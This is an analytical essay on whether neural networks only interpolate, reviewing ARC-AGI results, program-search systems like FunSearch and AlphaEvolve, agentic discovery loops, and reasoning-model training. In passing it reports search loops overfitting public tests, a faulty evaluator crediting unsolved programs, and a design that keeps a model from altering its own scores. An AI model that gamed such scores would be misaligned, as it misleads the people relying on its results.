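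Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough. He thought o3 had used search to overcome language models' inability to recombine knowledge. He speculated that it explored many possible chains of written reasoning and used an evaluator model to choose among them, perhaps a little like AlphaZero's tree search.

OpenAI had disclosed much less. It told ARC Prize only that it had trained the tested version on 75% of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much the training had helped. OpenAI later confirmed that the o3 it released in April 2025 was not the version ARC Prize had tested.

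o3's result, the most famous on Chollet's test, supports his view only if he guessed the model's mechanism correctly. Even if he did, o3 lacked the kind of programs he had asked for, which a computer can run to check whether they reproduce the examples. Its "programs" were instructions in ordinary language, so another model had to evaluate them, and Chollet warned that these evaluations might be wrong on tasks unlike the model's training data.

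### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same format and harder puzzles, each of which at least two untrained people had solved. ARC Prize (2025) reports scores from the end of that year. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% by itself, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31%. The company Poetiq then put Gemini 3 Pro in a scaffold that repeatedly proposed and checked solutions. This raised its score to 54% and its cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

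A better model soon made that scaffold unnecessary. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2026. In the public competition, where programs must run offline, the best score on the private puzzles was 24% in 2025. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the best score a year later was 91.25%, based on the December 4 results, and that four teams passed 85%.

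ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small computer games that have no instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, work out the goal and reach it, preferably in few moves. Chollet (2026) reports that people could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1% at launch.

The early failures fit the interpolation objection well. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* summarizes an analysis of 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models kept mistaking the new games for old ones such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout. GPT-5.5 decided that one game, which was about key combinations, might be Breakout because there seemed to be bricks at the top and a paddle, and it wasted its moves on that theory.

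Scaffolds that people wrote for a particular game did not fix this. The Decoder reports that in another test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made scaffold and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Whatever the scaffold's designers knew about the first game did not help with the second.

Within nine months of the launch, the best models had nearly or completely solved the games, but their scores depended heavily on the setup. ARC Prize's standard setup passes on only the notes that a model saves between moves. A "provider adapter" uses features of the model provider's own interface that preserve the model's hidden reasoning and condense long histories instead of cutting them off. The table compares each model's scores in a minimal setup and a fuller one.

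| Test | Model | Minimal setup | Fuller setup | What the fuller setup added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o (2024) | 5% | 43% | 2,048 programs and an exact test on the examples |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 31% | 54% | Repeated proposals and checks |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% | 38.3% | Memory of its own reasoning |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 98.6% | Memory of its own reasoning |
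| ARC-AGI-3 | Gemini 4 Argon (December 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% | Provider adapter |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | 70.3% | 100% | Memory of its own reasoning |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and are for the model's highest reasoning setting. It reached 99.9% at a slightly lower setting. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in the standard setup in December, at 81.2%.

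### Whether needing help shows that networks interpolate

People who hold this view could point to the two columns of scores, which show that every network did better with search. But a network may need search for reasons unrelated to its training data. Most people can easily multiply two six-digit numbers on paper but not in their heads. They fail because they run out of memory, not because they can only blend calculations they have seen before.

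GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 puzzled OpenAI, since the model had already solved longstanding open problems in mathematics. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the official setup, the model lost its reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the improvement to letting the model keep its reasoning and condensing its history. Neither setting proposes moves, checks them or contains any knowledge of the games, so the model's main problem was apparently that it couldn't remember what it had already worked out.

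GPT-4o's rise from 5% to 43% is better evidence for the view, because the added component was a search with an exact test, and GPT-4o rarely got the answer without it. But the right program had to be among GPT-4o's own 2,048 proposals, so the result shows only that its single best guess was usually wrong.

The newest systems also make it hard to tell who supplied the added part. In a further experiment, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in a scaffold where it could write and execute code. For each game it built its own tools, including search algorithms, planners and programs that compared its predictions with what happened. In one maze game with guards, it wrote a maze solver, then a program for combat, then one for moving patrols. This is a hybrid by Marcus's definition, because an interpreter ran the code. But the model wrote the search itself after seeing the problem, whereas engineers wrote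 AlphaGo's. If a network can write the missing part whenever it needs one, then needing that part doesn't limit it much.

Other results count against Chollet's particular remedy. *ARC-AGI 2025* quotes the organizers' report on the 2024 competition, in which they acknowledged that nobody had yet tried the kind of network-guided search he favored and that program search guided by deep learning did not clearly beat brute force. The winners of both the 2024 and 2025 competitions used test-time training, which adjusts the network's parameters on the examples in each new puzzle before it produces an answer. This adapts the system to the puzzle, as Chollet wanted, but by ordinary curve fitting.

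For each puzzle, the CompressARC system starts with a randomly initialized network of 76,000 parameters and trains it only on that puzzle, with no branching search. Chollet and colleagues report that it solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes on each. A program-search system won the 2020 ARC competition with roughly the same score.

*Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes how a team at the technology company Cognizant trained a network to guide an evolutionary search. This worked less well than they had hoped, but the small model they had built to propose candidates solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles on its own. However, the model had trained on ARC data, and it scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2.

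Chollet and his colleagues reasonably reply that these networks may be better prepared for the puzzles rather than better at handling novelty. During one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think named the right ARC colors, although the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the model's training data included many such puzzles. The same doubt applies to ARC-AGI-3, because newer models came out after the format was public. Claude Opus 5 improved on its predecessor far less on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3, and did worse than its predecessor on a Witness game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

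This reply defends the claim that networks generalize only near their training data, but it also weakens the claim that hybrids confirm it. If practice on similar puzzles explains the high scores, it may also explain much of the hybrids' success.

### Whether the sceptics predicted hybrids or moved the line

No result can refute the view if its holders count every success as a success for hybrids and every failure as a failure for networks. Their dated statements help show whether they do this.

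Marcus and Chollet recommended hybrids before the o3 result, so their position wasn't an excuse invented after it. Marcus proposed combining networks with symbolic methods in his 2018 critique of deep learning. In his 2017 essay *The future of deep learning*, Chollet predicted systems that would blend networks with algorithmic modules for search and reasoning. He described a network-guided program search to Patel in some detail in June 2024, six months before the o3 result.

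Their more specific forecasts were less accurate. In the same interview, Chollet doubted that a language model would score 80% on his test within a year. In an October 2024 discussion with Chollet, Knoop acknowledged that o1, the model before o3, could search and backtrack through its reasoning, but he described it as another case of improving accuracy by adding to the training data. He listed it among the approaches that could not beat the test, and predicted that the solution would come from an outsider rather than a commercial lab training massive models.

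Two months later o3 scored 87.5%, and Chollet credited the whole series, o1 included, with fixing language models' central weakness through search. He had therefore reclassified the same family of models, and the main thing that had changed was its score. OpenAI hadn't revealed a search that would have justified the new classification.

Chollet said he was surprised, and wrote that everyone's intuitions about AI would have to change. He had earlier told Patel that he would change his mind about language models if he saw many cases in which a model adapted on the spot to a task that was truly new to it. The ARC-AGI-3 results come close to this, depending on how new the games were to the models. ARC Prize regards GPT-6 Astra as real progress towards generalization but not as general intelligence, since the games are small and have fixed rules and goals. Its next test, planned for early 2027,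 is meant to measure the ability to invent new ideas.

A series of harder tests isn't evidence of bad faith. In December 2024 Chollet said the series could stop once people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. The definition of a hybrid is a bigger problem. If any model that can run code is a hybrid, almost no leading system still counts as a network alone, and the claim about networks alone is hard to refute mainly because hardly anyone uses them that way. The view is testable only if its holders say in advance which additions make a network a hybrid, and then compare the same network with and without them on tasks unlike its training data.

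### What this view concedes about deployed AI

If networks alone can't go beyond their training data but hybrids can, as this view holds, then the interpolation objection doesn't show that the AI systems people use are limited, because companies build and sell hybrids. Today's agents are hybrids too, so a sceptic who sets AlphaGo aside because it was a hybrid can't then argue that agents are harmless because networks only interpolate.

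The additions also tend to become part of the product. At the end of 2025, ARC Prize expected the scaffolds that outsiders were building around commercial models to move behind the companies' own interfaces. The features that raised the ARC-AGI-3 scores in 2026 were already behind OpenAI's interface. According to The Decoder, Chollet defended their use in the test by saying that OpenAI had not developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and that every customer who builds on its models could use them.

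The cost of search has fallen quickly, which weakens any reassurance some people might still take from it. For its best score, o3 needed $4,560 per puzzle. The 2025 competition winner spent about $0.20 per puzzle on the harder ARC-AGI-2. It scored only 24%, but a year later four teams passed 85% with programs that also run offline.

 It scored only 24%, but a year later four teams passed 85% with programs that also run offline.

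Chollet and colleagues described a more substantial limit in January 2026. They wrote that AI reasoning systems can reliably automate a kind of task under two conditions: the training data must cover the knowledge it requires, and something must be able to check the results. These conditions apply to the whole system, including its scaffold. Anyone who accepts this third view and still thinks deployed AI is too uninventive to be dangerous would have to show that dangerous plans don't meet these conditions.

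## Whether new results come from the loop or from the language model

The three views differ on whether the loop or the language model supplies a hybrid system's new results. If the loop does, the system can go beyond its training data even when its model only interpolates, whereas if the model does, it must be able to produce more than the interpolation objection implies. Evolutionary program search is well suited to investigating this because researchers can replace the model, simplify the loop or restate the problem, and see how the results change.

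### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues applied FunSearch to the cap set problem in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). The task is to choose as many as possible of the 6,561 points with eight coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, without any three lying on a line, where lines wrap around from 2 back to 0. The largest previously known set had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512.

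The researchers wrote most of the program themselves. It went through the points in order of priority and added each one unless doing so completed a line. The language model wrote only the function that assigned the priorities, starting from a version that rated every point the same. Unlike those of AlphaZero's network, the model's parameters stayed fixed during the search, so results from the search could influence it only through its prompts.

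Only 4 of 140 runs found the 512-point set, so a team that stopped after 20 runs would more likely than not have missed it. The discoveries took on the order of a million samples. The choice of language model mattered little, as long as the model had trained on enough code. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think of the model as a source of varied, valid programs that occasionally contain an interesting idea. On this account, the new results come mostly from the loop.

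AlphaEvolve's best-known discovery is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of numbers, called matrices. The school method takes 64 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49, and for 56 years nobody found one with fewer that worked for ordinary numbers and could also serve as a building block for larger matrices. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports one that takes 48 and uses complex numbers.

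AlphaEvolve's language models wrote a program that searched for the 48 multiplications, and the new method appeared only when AlphaEvolve ran that program. The starting version adjusted a set of numbers in small steps until they described a correct way to multiply. Over 15 rounds of edits, the models added random noise to help the program explore, and a penalty that pushed the numbers towards whole and half values so that rounding them would give an exact answer.

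Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it for about 20%. It needed thousands of samples, whereas FunSearch had needed millions. It also did better with better language models, while FunSearch had gained nothing from larger ones. The language model apparently contributed more to the results as models improved, though AlphaEvolve also had richer prompts than FunSearch and could change whole files of code.

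Newer systems have improved on some of these results, including one on the kissing number, the largest number of non-overlapping spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size. In 11 dimensions, the best known arrangement had 592 spheres until AlphaEvolve found one with 593. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild*, describe how AI agents on a shared platform discussed the problem, built on one another's solutions and reached 594, then 604. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (2026) reports new bounds in nineteen dimensions. These results are modest compared with the theorems that AI systems proved later in 2026, but researchers have analyzed evolutionary search much more thoroughly.

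### What the model changes from one program to the next

Pelleriti and colleagues, who found that a winning program usually has few ancestors, also examined what the model did at each step of their recorded runs. The runs used four evolutionary frameworks and five language models and produced 10,672 different programs. Another language model sorted every edit into one or more of nine types.

The most common type of edit was tuning, which means changing the constants in a program without changing its method. Other types were the most likely to raise the score. Restructuring the algorithm raised the odds of an improvement by a factor of 1.55, and making the program more efficient raised them by a factor of 1.61. Adding an outside software library had the largest factor, 3.58, but this figure is the least reliable. It is based on 104 edits, and this was the one category in which the sorting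 model's labels did not match people's labels well.

The search also repeated itself. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the model added were identical to lines it had deleted in the same lineage, usually about five iterations earlier. This share grew during 118 of the 121 runs.

To find out how much of the progress came from tuning alone, Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of evolutionary runs on mathematical tasks and tuned their constants with a standard optimization method. The method tried 24 settings per program, choosing most of them based on earlier scores. Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs. It matched or beat the best score the evolutionary run eventually reached on 13 of the 15 programs for which the researchers could compare the two. On one geometry problem, the full run reached a score of 0.521, while tuning a program from the middle of that run reached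 0.886.

The late gains in these runs mostly didn't require a language model's ideas or evolution, but they did require search, because the tuner is a search loop. The tuner started from programs that already contained a method written by a language model and selected earlier in the run, so the experiment doesn't show whether tuning the original program would have improved it.

Pelleriti and colleagues also gave the model the exact prompts that had led to 36 breakthroughs, ten times each. It almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically reached 76% of the original's score. This may mean that many different programs could have served as the breakthrough. The evidence is weak, though, because a breakthrough often improves the score by only a few per cent, so a program that reaches 76% of its score may be worse than the one the model was trying to improve.

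### Sampling without evolution

A more direct test is to remove most of the loop. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, did this for nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve is not public, so they used the open-source system ShinkaEvolve instead and compared it with two much simpler methods. All three used Google's Gemini 2.5 models and had a budget of $20 per problem.

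Independent sampling is best-of-$N$ sampling applied to whole programs, so no attempt affects any other. Conditioned sampling works in batches and includes in each new prompt some earlier programs, chosen at random from those that ran without crashing. It uses the programs' scores only to choose the final answer.

Conditioned sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and independent sampling did so on four. The table shows five of the nine problems. AlphaEvolve's figures are only for reference, since AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance.

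| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Conditioned sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher is better) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
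| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the cost, so the count of six out of nine is imprecise. But on most of the problems, methods without evolution did not do much worse, which suggests that evolution was not responsible for most of these discoveries.

The kissing number is the main exception. None of the $20 methods came close to even 592, the record before AlphaEvolve. Gideoni and colleagues observe that language models usually try to write down an arrangement from scratch instead of extending a known one. AlphaEvolve evolved a series of search programs, each of which started from the best arrangement found so far and tried to improve it. A loop that accumulates progress probably matters most for this sort of problem. We can't be sure, because AlphaEvolve also had a different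 budget, and nobody has published a run of plain sampling with the same budget and expert guidance.

### What successful sampling implies about the network

If plain sampling is enough to solve a problem, the model could already generate the solution and the checker only selected it. A sceptic could welcome this, because it suggests that the system can find only what its network could already write. That is close to the view that the whole system inherits its network's limits.

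Independent sampling from Gemini 2.5 models, with no feedback between attempts, matched or slightly beat AlphaEvolve on two problems where AlphaEvolve had improved on the best known result. The models' training data ended in January 2025, months before AlphaEvolve's results came out, so it didn't contain the answers. This is poor support for the interpolation objection, which also makes a claim about the network's limits. Either the network can go beyond its training data, or blending familiar pieces of code is enough to beat published records. In the second case, a network that "only interpolates" can do more than the objection suggests.

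The second explanation seems more likely for these problems, because running a program can produce something new even if every line of it resembles the training data. For example, a model might write a program that combines two textbook optimization methods, tries thousands of arrangements of circles, and returns the best. AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication result also came from running such a program. A program sampled from the model without the loop can still contain a search that the model wrote.

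The experiment therefore shows that the computation outside the network can be very ordinary, but not what a network could find without any. Removing most of the search procedure that engineers had built made little difference, and anyone who credits the novelty to that procedure would have to explain this result.

### Who formulates the problem

The uncertainty inequality is another example of how much depends on people. It concerns how tightly a function and its frequency spectrum can both be confined, and the task is to lower an upper bound as far as possible. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both sampling methods all lowered the best published bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, but no further.

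Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions that was easier to optimize. All three methods they ran reached 0.3482 for the same $20. The new formulation improved the bound about twenty times as much as the search had under the old one. A program still had to search for the better bound, but it couldn't find that bound until a person changed what it was searching through.

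FunSearch had benefited from similar help. In one task, it raised a lower bound on how fast the largest cap sets grow as dimensions are added, from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers read the winning program, noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates symmetrically, and told FunSearch to consider only solutions with that symmetry. This smaller search raised the bound to 2.2202, a gain more than four times as large as the first. The symmetry was already in FunSearch's program, but it took a person to recognize it and use it.

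The people who use AlphaEvolve do much of this work before a run starts. In a diagram by Novikov and colleagues, a human defines "What?" and the system figures out "How?". In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems and noticed that a good formulation, or a hint about a relevant theorem, could decide whether a run improved on the known bound or got stuck. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with AlphaEvolve, found that the experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring until the system produced valid solutions.

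The wording of the prompt can also affect the results. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes expert advice, such as placing circles at the corners. The system found the best known packing in all three runs with this prompt, but in one of three with a plain description of the task. Three runs are too few to measure the effect, but they show how easily someone comparing systems could credit the search procedure for knowledge that its users put in the prompt.

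Sceptics can reasonably point out that, in the published discoveries, people chose the problem, the scoring and often the space of possible answers. But this objection concerns what the designers asked for, while the interpolation objection concerns how far the network can get from its training data. A language model can also suggest a new formulation of a problem, and these experiments don't rule out that it would suggest a good one. Most of the systems didn't test this, because they kept the scoring program fixed.

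### When the loop rewards luck

The loop can add to what the model proposes only if its scores are informative. Scores for mathematical constructions are exact. Pelleriti and colleagues also studied programming contests, where the search used public tests and the contest's private tests determined the result. Two of the four frameworks overfitted on at least 30% of the contests they entered, meaning their programs improved on the public tests but not on the private ones. In one contest, OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests over its run. ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 in the same contest, although its public score went up.

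Gideoni and colleagues found a similar problem when they used automated systems to design scaffolds for a small language model. Each scaffold called the model several times to answer a question from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The systems tested dozens of scaffolds on one set of questions and kept the one with the best score. On new questions, all the winning scaffolds did worse than a majority vote, which asks the model the same question five or ten times and takes the most common answer.

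If 50 scaffolds all have a true accuracy of 30% and each takes a test of 100 questions, the luckiest will score about 40% by chance. A system that keeps that scaffold will seem to have gained ten percentage points, but the gain will vanish on the next test. The accuracy of the scaffolds in the actual experiment fell by more than 10% between the two sets of questions, compared with about 5% for majority voting. When the researchers retested the most promising candidates more often, independent sampling found a scaffold about as good as a vote among ten answers.

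In these cases, the loop supplied less novelty than it seemed to. We can't tell from these experiments whether the model could propose a better scaffold, because a noisy test would probably have failed to identify one.

### Changing the search strategy or the model

*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compares 30 search strategies, using more than 3.1 million samples. It tests them with four language models on three mathematical problems, and gives every strategy the same number of samples for each pair of model and problem. The baseline strategy always asks the model to modify the best program so far. The others add features such as a larger archive, several separate populations, or a selection rule like AlphaZero's.

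None of the strategies was reliably better than the baseline. The most promising one differed from the baseline only in choosing a random earlier program one time in five, and its advantage was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of strategies tested. The full OpenEvolve recipe ranked last. Some features helped on particular problems, so Gupta and colleagues recommend starting several strategies and dropping the weaker ones partway through. This raised the average score from 84.4% to 85.8%.

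The baseline is itself a search loop, so the study shows that elaborate loops add little to a simple one, not that search is useless. Changing the model had a much larger effect. The Heilbronn problem is to place points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. With the baseline strategy, a model with 3 billion parameters averaged 24.5%, while a different model with 20 billion averaged 91.3% with only a fifth as many attempts. The best scheme for switching between strategies raised the smaller model's score only to 35.9%. These results are hard to reconcile with the view FunSearch's designers held in 2023, that the loop could turn almost any competent source of code into discoveries.

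Proof-writing shows a similar pattern. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) connected a language model to the proof checker Lean and let it keep revising its proof, without prescribing how to divide up the problem. This loop solved 598 of 672 university competition problems with one attempt at each. Goedel-Architect, which has separate agents prove the parts of a planned proof, solved 597 with the same model, even though it had four attempts and started from informal proofs. With a stronger model, h1 also proved eight statements listed as open.

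The loop still mattered in these proofs, mainly because it gave the models feedback. On a sample of 100 problems, Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved fewer than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in an older, simple loop. In h1, which gave the models a more efficient way to work with Lean, Gemini 3 Flash solved more than Opus 4.5 on the same budget. A poor connection to the checker can therefore make a model seem less capable than it is.

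### Letting the model run its own experiments

In the systems so far, the model gets feedback on its programs mostly through the official score. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) lets the model write and run its own tests between submissions. The paper also tests an otherwise identical version in which the model can't run experiments, which makes this one of the cleanest comparisons available.

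One task was bin packing, where items arrive one at a time and a program must fit them into as few bins as possible. In 2023, FunSearch had found a rule that beat the standard one, Best Fit, which puts each item where it leaves the least space. The table shows how many more bins each method used than a theoretical minimum, on a standard set of problems not used in the search. The ranges cover the averages for three language models.

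| Method | Excess bins |
|---|---|
| Best Fit | 5.8% |
| FunSearch's rule | 5.3% |
| OpenEvolve, and AgenticEvolve without experiments | 5.0–5.6% |
| AgenticEvolve with experiments | 2.9–4.1% |

In one run, the improvement came from analysis the agent did before its first submission. The agent generated 400 sequences of items and measured where Best Fit wasted space. The items had sizes from 20 to 100, and the agent found that 58% of the waste was in bins with less than 20 units left, where no item could fit. It then estimated how much space a bin would eventually waste, given how much it had left, and wrote a rule that put each item where it would reduce this estimated waste the most. The first program it submitted cut the excess from 6.6% to 5.4%.

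The version without experiments had the same model, memory of earlier attempts and official scores, so what the model already knew was evidently not enough. The extra information came from running code, but no engineer had told the agent to measure gaps of less than 20 units. The model chose that experiment and worked out what to do with the result, so it no longer makes much sense to divide the credit between the model and the loop.

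The system can also get such information without experiments, but less efficiently. In another task, it had to recover equations from data, and one equation contained a wave whose frequency the standard fitting method kept getting wrong. With experiments, two of the three agents scanned the possible frequencies and found the right equation in their first submission. Without experiments, the model had to use its official submissions as tests and found the equation on its 107th submission. Over twelve problems, AgenticEvolve recovered eleven equations with experiments and six without, though Peng and colleagues ran each method only once per problem. Experiments made bin-packing runs several times as expensive, but the results were still better at equal cost.

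*AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) lets the model direct the search. A conventional system follows a fixed rule to choose which earlier programs the model sees. Here the model looks through a database of every previous attempt, selects which to build on, runs its own tests and chooses when to submit. A separate server does the scoring, so the model can't change its own results.

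In one task, AgentDiscover cut a program's running time on a simulated processor to 1,016 cycles for $25. EvoX, the best system with a human-designed search, reached 1,098 cycles after spending $118 on the same model. On eleven other tasks where every system used the same model, AgentDiscover had the best score on seven and tied for the best on four. Its bound of 1.50274 for the first autocorrelation inequality also improves on AlphaEvolve's 1.5053, but the model could search the web in that experiment, so it may have built on results published after AlphaEvolve's.

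The scores came from single runs, and errors in the evaluator can distort them. On a signal-processing task, AgentDiscover scored 0.926 with an evaluator from earlier work, well ahead of 0.823 for the next best system. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that this evaluator gave credit to programs that hadn't solved the task. After they corrected it, AgentDiscover scored 0.795 and the next best system scored 0.779.

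The model's proposals also depended on the text already in its context. When the search had stalled for more than five submissions, starting a new session improved its chances of progress. The new session used the same model and database but started without the previous session's long chain of reasoning. So the scaffold affects which ideas the model proposes, even when the model directs the search. Farahbakhsh and colleagues have not yet analyzed which strategies their agents followed, so we don't know whether the agents applied textbook search methods or devised their own.

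## What changes when the model does the searching itself

In AgentDiscover the model directed the search, but ordinary code still stored the attempts and computed the scores. Researchers have also moved search into the learned component, either by training a network on the results of searches or by having a language model write out its search as text. This makes it harder to say which part of the system found something, and to apply an objection that concerns only one part.

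### Chess without search

AlphaGo Zero's network played Go well without search because it had learned from earlier searches. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested how well a chess network could play without search after learning from another program's searches. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a conventional engine that looks many moves ahead, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. At 50 milliseconds each, a single computer would need about 24 years to calculate the resulting 15.3 billion estimates.

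The researchers then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to reproduce the estimates. The largest version had 270 million parameters. The transformer rates each legal move and plays the highest-rated one, without examining any replies.

It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but did much worse against other programs. The ratings in the table come from a tournament between programs, so they are not comparable with ratings from games against people.

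| Player | Search during play | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's policy network | None | 1,777 |
| AlphaZero's value network | None | 1,992 |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2,470 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | None | 2,299 |
| Leela Chess Zero's value network | None | 2,418 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 400 simulations | 2,858 |
| Stockfish, as used for the training data | 50 milliseconds per move | 2,711 |

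The transformer's parameters encode a function that approximates the results of Stockfish's searches. It could not have simply memorized those results, since it solved 95.4% of a set of 10,000 puzzles and only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data. AlphaZero with search solved about as many. Solving a puzzle required the whole sequence of moves, so the network had to judge several new positions correctly in a row.

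The transformer was an imperfect copy of its teacher: a gap of 412 points means that it would score only about 9% in games between them. It also had help in winning positions. When it rated each of its five best moves over 99% certain to win, it tended to switch aimlessly between plans, so the program checked the moves with Stockfish and, if Stockfish also rated them that highly, played the engine's choice among the five.

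With the number of parameters held fixed, smaller versions of the network improved as layers were added, up to about 16, and then levelled off. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that a transformer may carry out successive steps of a calculation in successive layers. If so, the number of layers limits how many steps it can carry out before it answers.

If we describe this network as interpolating between stored search results, then interpolation is enough for grandmaster-level play in positions that are almost all new, which is more than people who raise the objection usually allow. The experiment is weaker evidence about new strategies, because the network learned from an engine that plays better than it does.

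### Search written out as text

A language model can write down intermediate results and read them back, which lets it do longer calculations than its layers alone allow. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) compares this method with search run by ordinary code. Its model is a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters, trained on text records of chess and three other games. Given a position, the model lists legal moves with an estimated value for each, then writes its choice.

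For external search, they put this model inside a tree search like AlphaZero's. The model supplied the priors and values, and it also replaced the rules of chess, by writing out the position that follows each move and recognizing when the game was over. Its estimated rating rose from 2,923 with no search to 2,988 with 100 simulations and 3,209 with 2,000. (These figures come from a different pool of players from those in the table, and the versions with search were too slow to play at the speed the rating scale assumes.)

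For internal search, the model was trained further on search trees converted into text. The prompt specifies how many moves to consider and how far ahead to look. The model lists the most promising moves, writes out the position after each, lists and rates the opponent's replies, and then revises its assessment of the first moves. In one example, it initially preferred a move to d6. After writing out the replies to its top three moves, it switched to a capture on g6, the only move that won.

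The model produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 test positions, and it played better when the researchers let it write longer trees. No outside program chose what to examine next or carried values back up the tree. The search also received no new information, so the improvement came from applying more computation to information the model already contained.

The model also applied the rules it had learned to positions far from its training data. On randomly generated boards that never arise in normal play, its chosen move was legal 99.6% of the time. It had learned how the pieces move in general, whereas Marcus's small networks never learned to copy an odd number. This result doesn't show that the model played well on those boards.

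### How reasoning models learn to search

Schultz and colleagues trained their model on examples of searches. Most reasoning models learn a less structured way of searching. Suppose such a model has to make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13. It might start with 13 + 10 = 23, find that 23 + 9 − 4 is 28 and 23 − 9 + 4 is 18, and write that this start looks unpromising. It then goes back to the original numbers, tries 13 − 9 = 4, and finds the answer from there.

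This has the parts of a search loop. The policy prior supplies the next thing to try, the model's assessment of the result serves as a learned evaluator, and the text is the memory. Since every new word depends on everything written so far, a recorded failure makes the model less likely to repeat the same start. The model also selects which partial solutions to keep, which ordinary code did in Tree of Thoughts. It can make mistakes at every stage, including by abandoning a good idea.

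Training usually rewards only the final answer. In a common method, the model attempts one problem several times, an automatic checker marks each attempt right (1) or wrong (0), and the training program subtracts the average mark from each one to get a score. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the average is 0.125, so the successful attempt scores +0.875 and each failure scores −0.125. The program then adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. If checking and backtracking help produce right answers, they become more common without anyone writing examples of them.

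According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), reasoning behaviours of this kind arise spontaneously during such training, without an outside program making the model reflect on its work. Another review, *Primitives and Paths* (2026), stresses the habits a model already has when training starts, citing research that links successful self-improvement to four of them: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the goal. Training cannot reinforce these habits in a model that never shows them.

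The training is itself a search loop, but unlike AlphaZero, it has no separate rule for trying options that the model rates poorly. The only candidates are the attempts the model writes. If all eight fail, the average score is zero, no attempt differs from the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

### Whether the training widens a model's range

Reinforcement learning might teach a model to solve new kinds of problem, or it might only make the model more reliable at those it could already solve. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) investigates this using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. The example below uses invented numbers for two problems.

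| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

After training, the model looks much better if it gets one attempt per problem. But it can no longer solve B at all, whereas the original (base) model would almost certainly solve both problems in 256 attempts.

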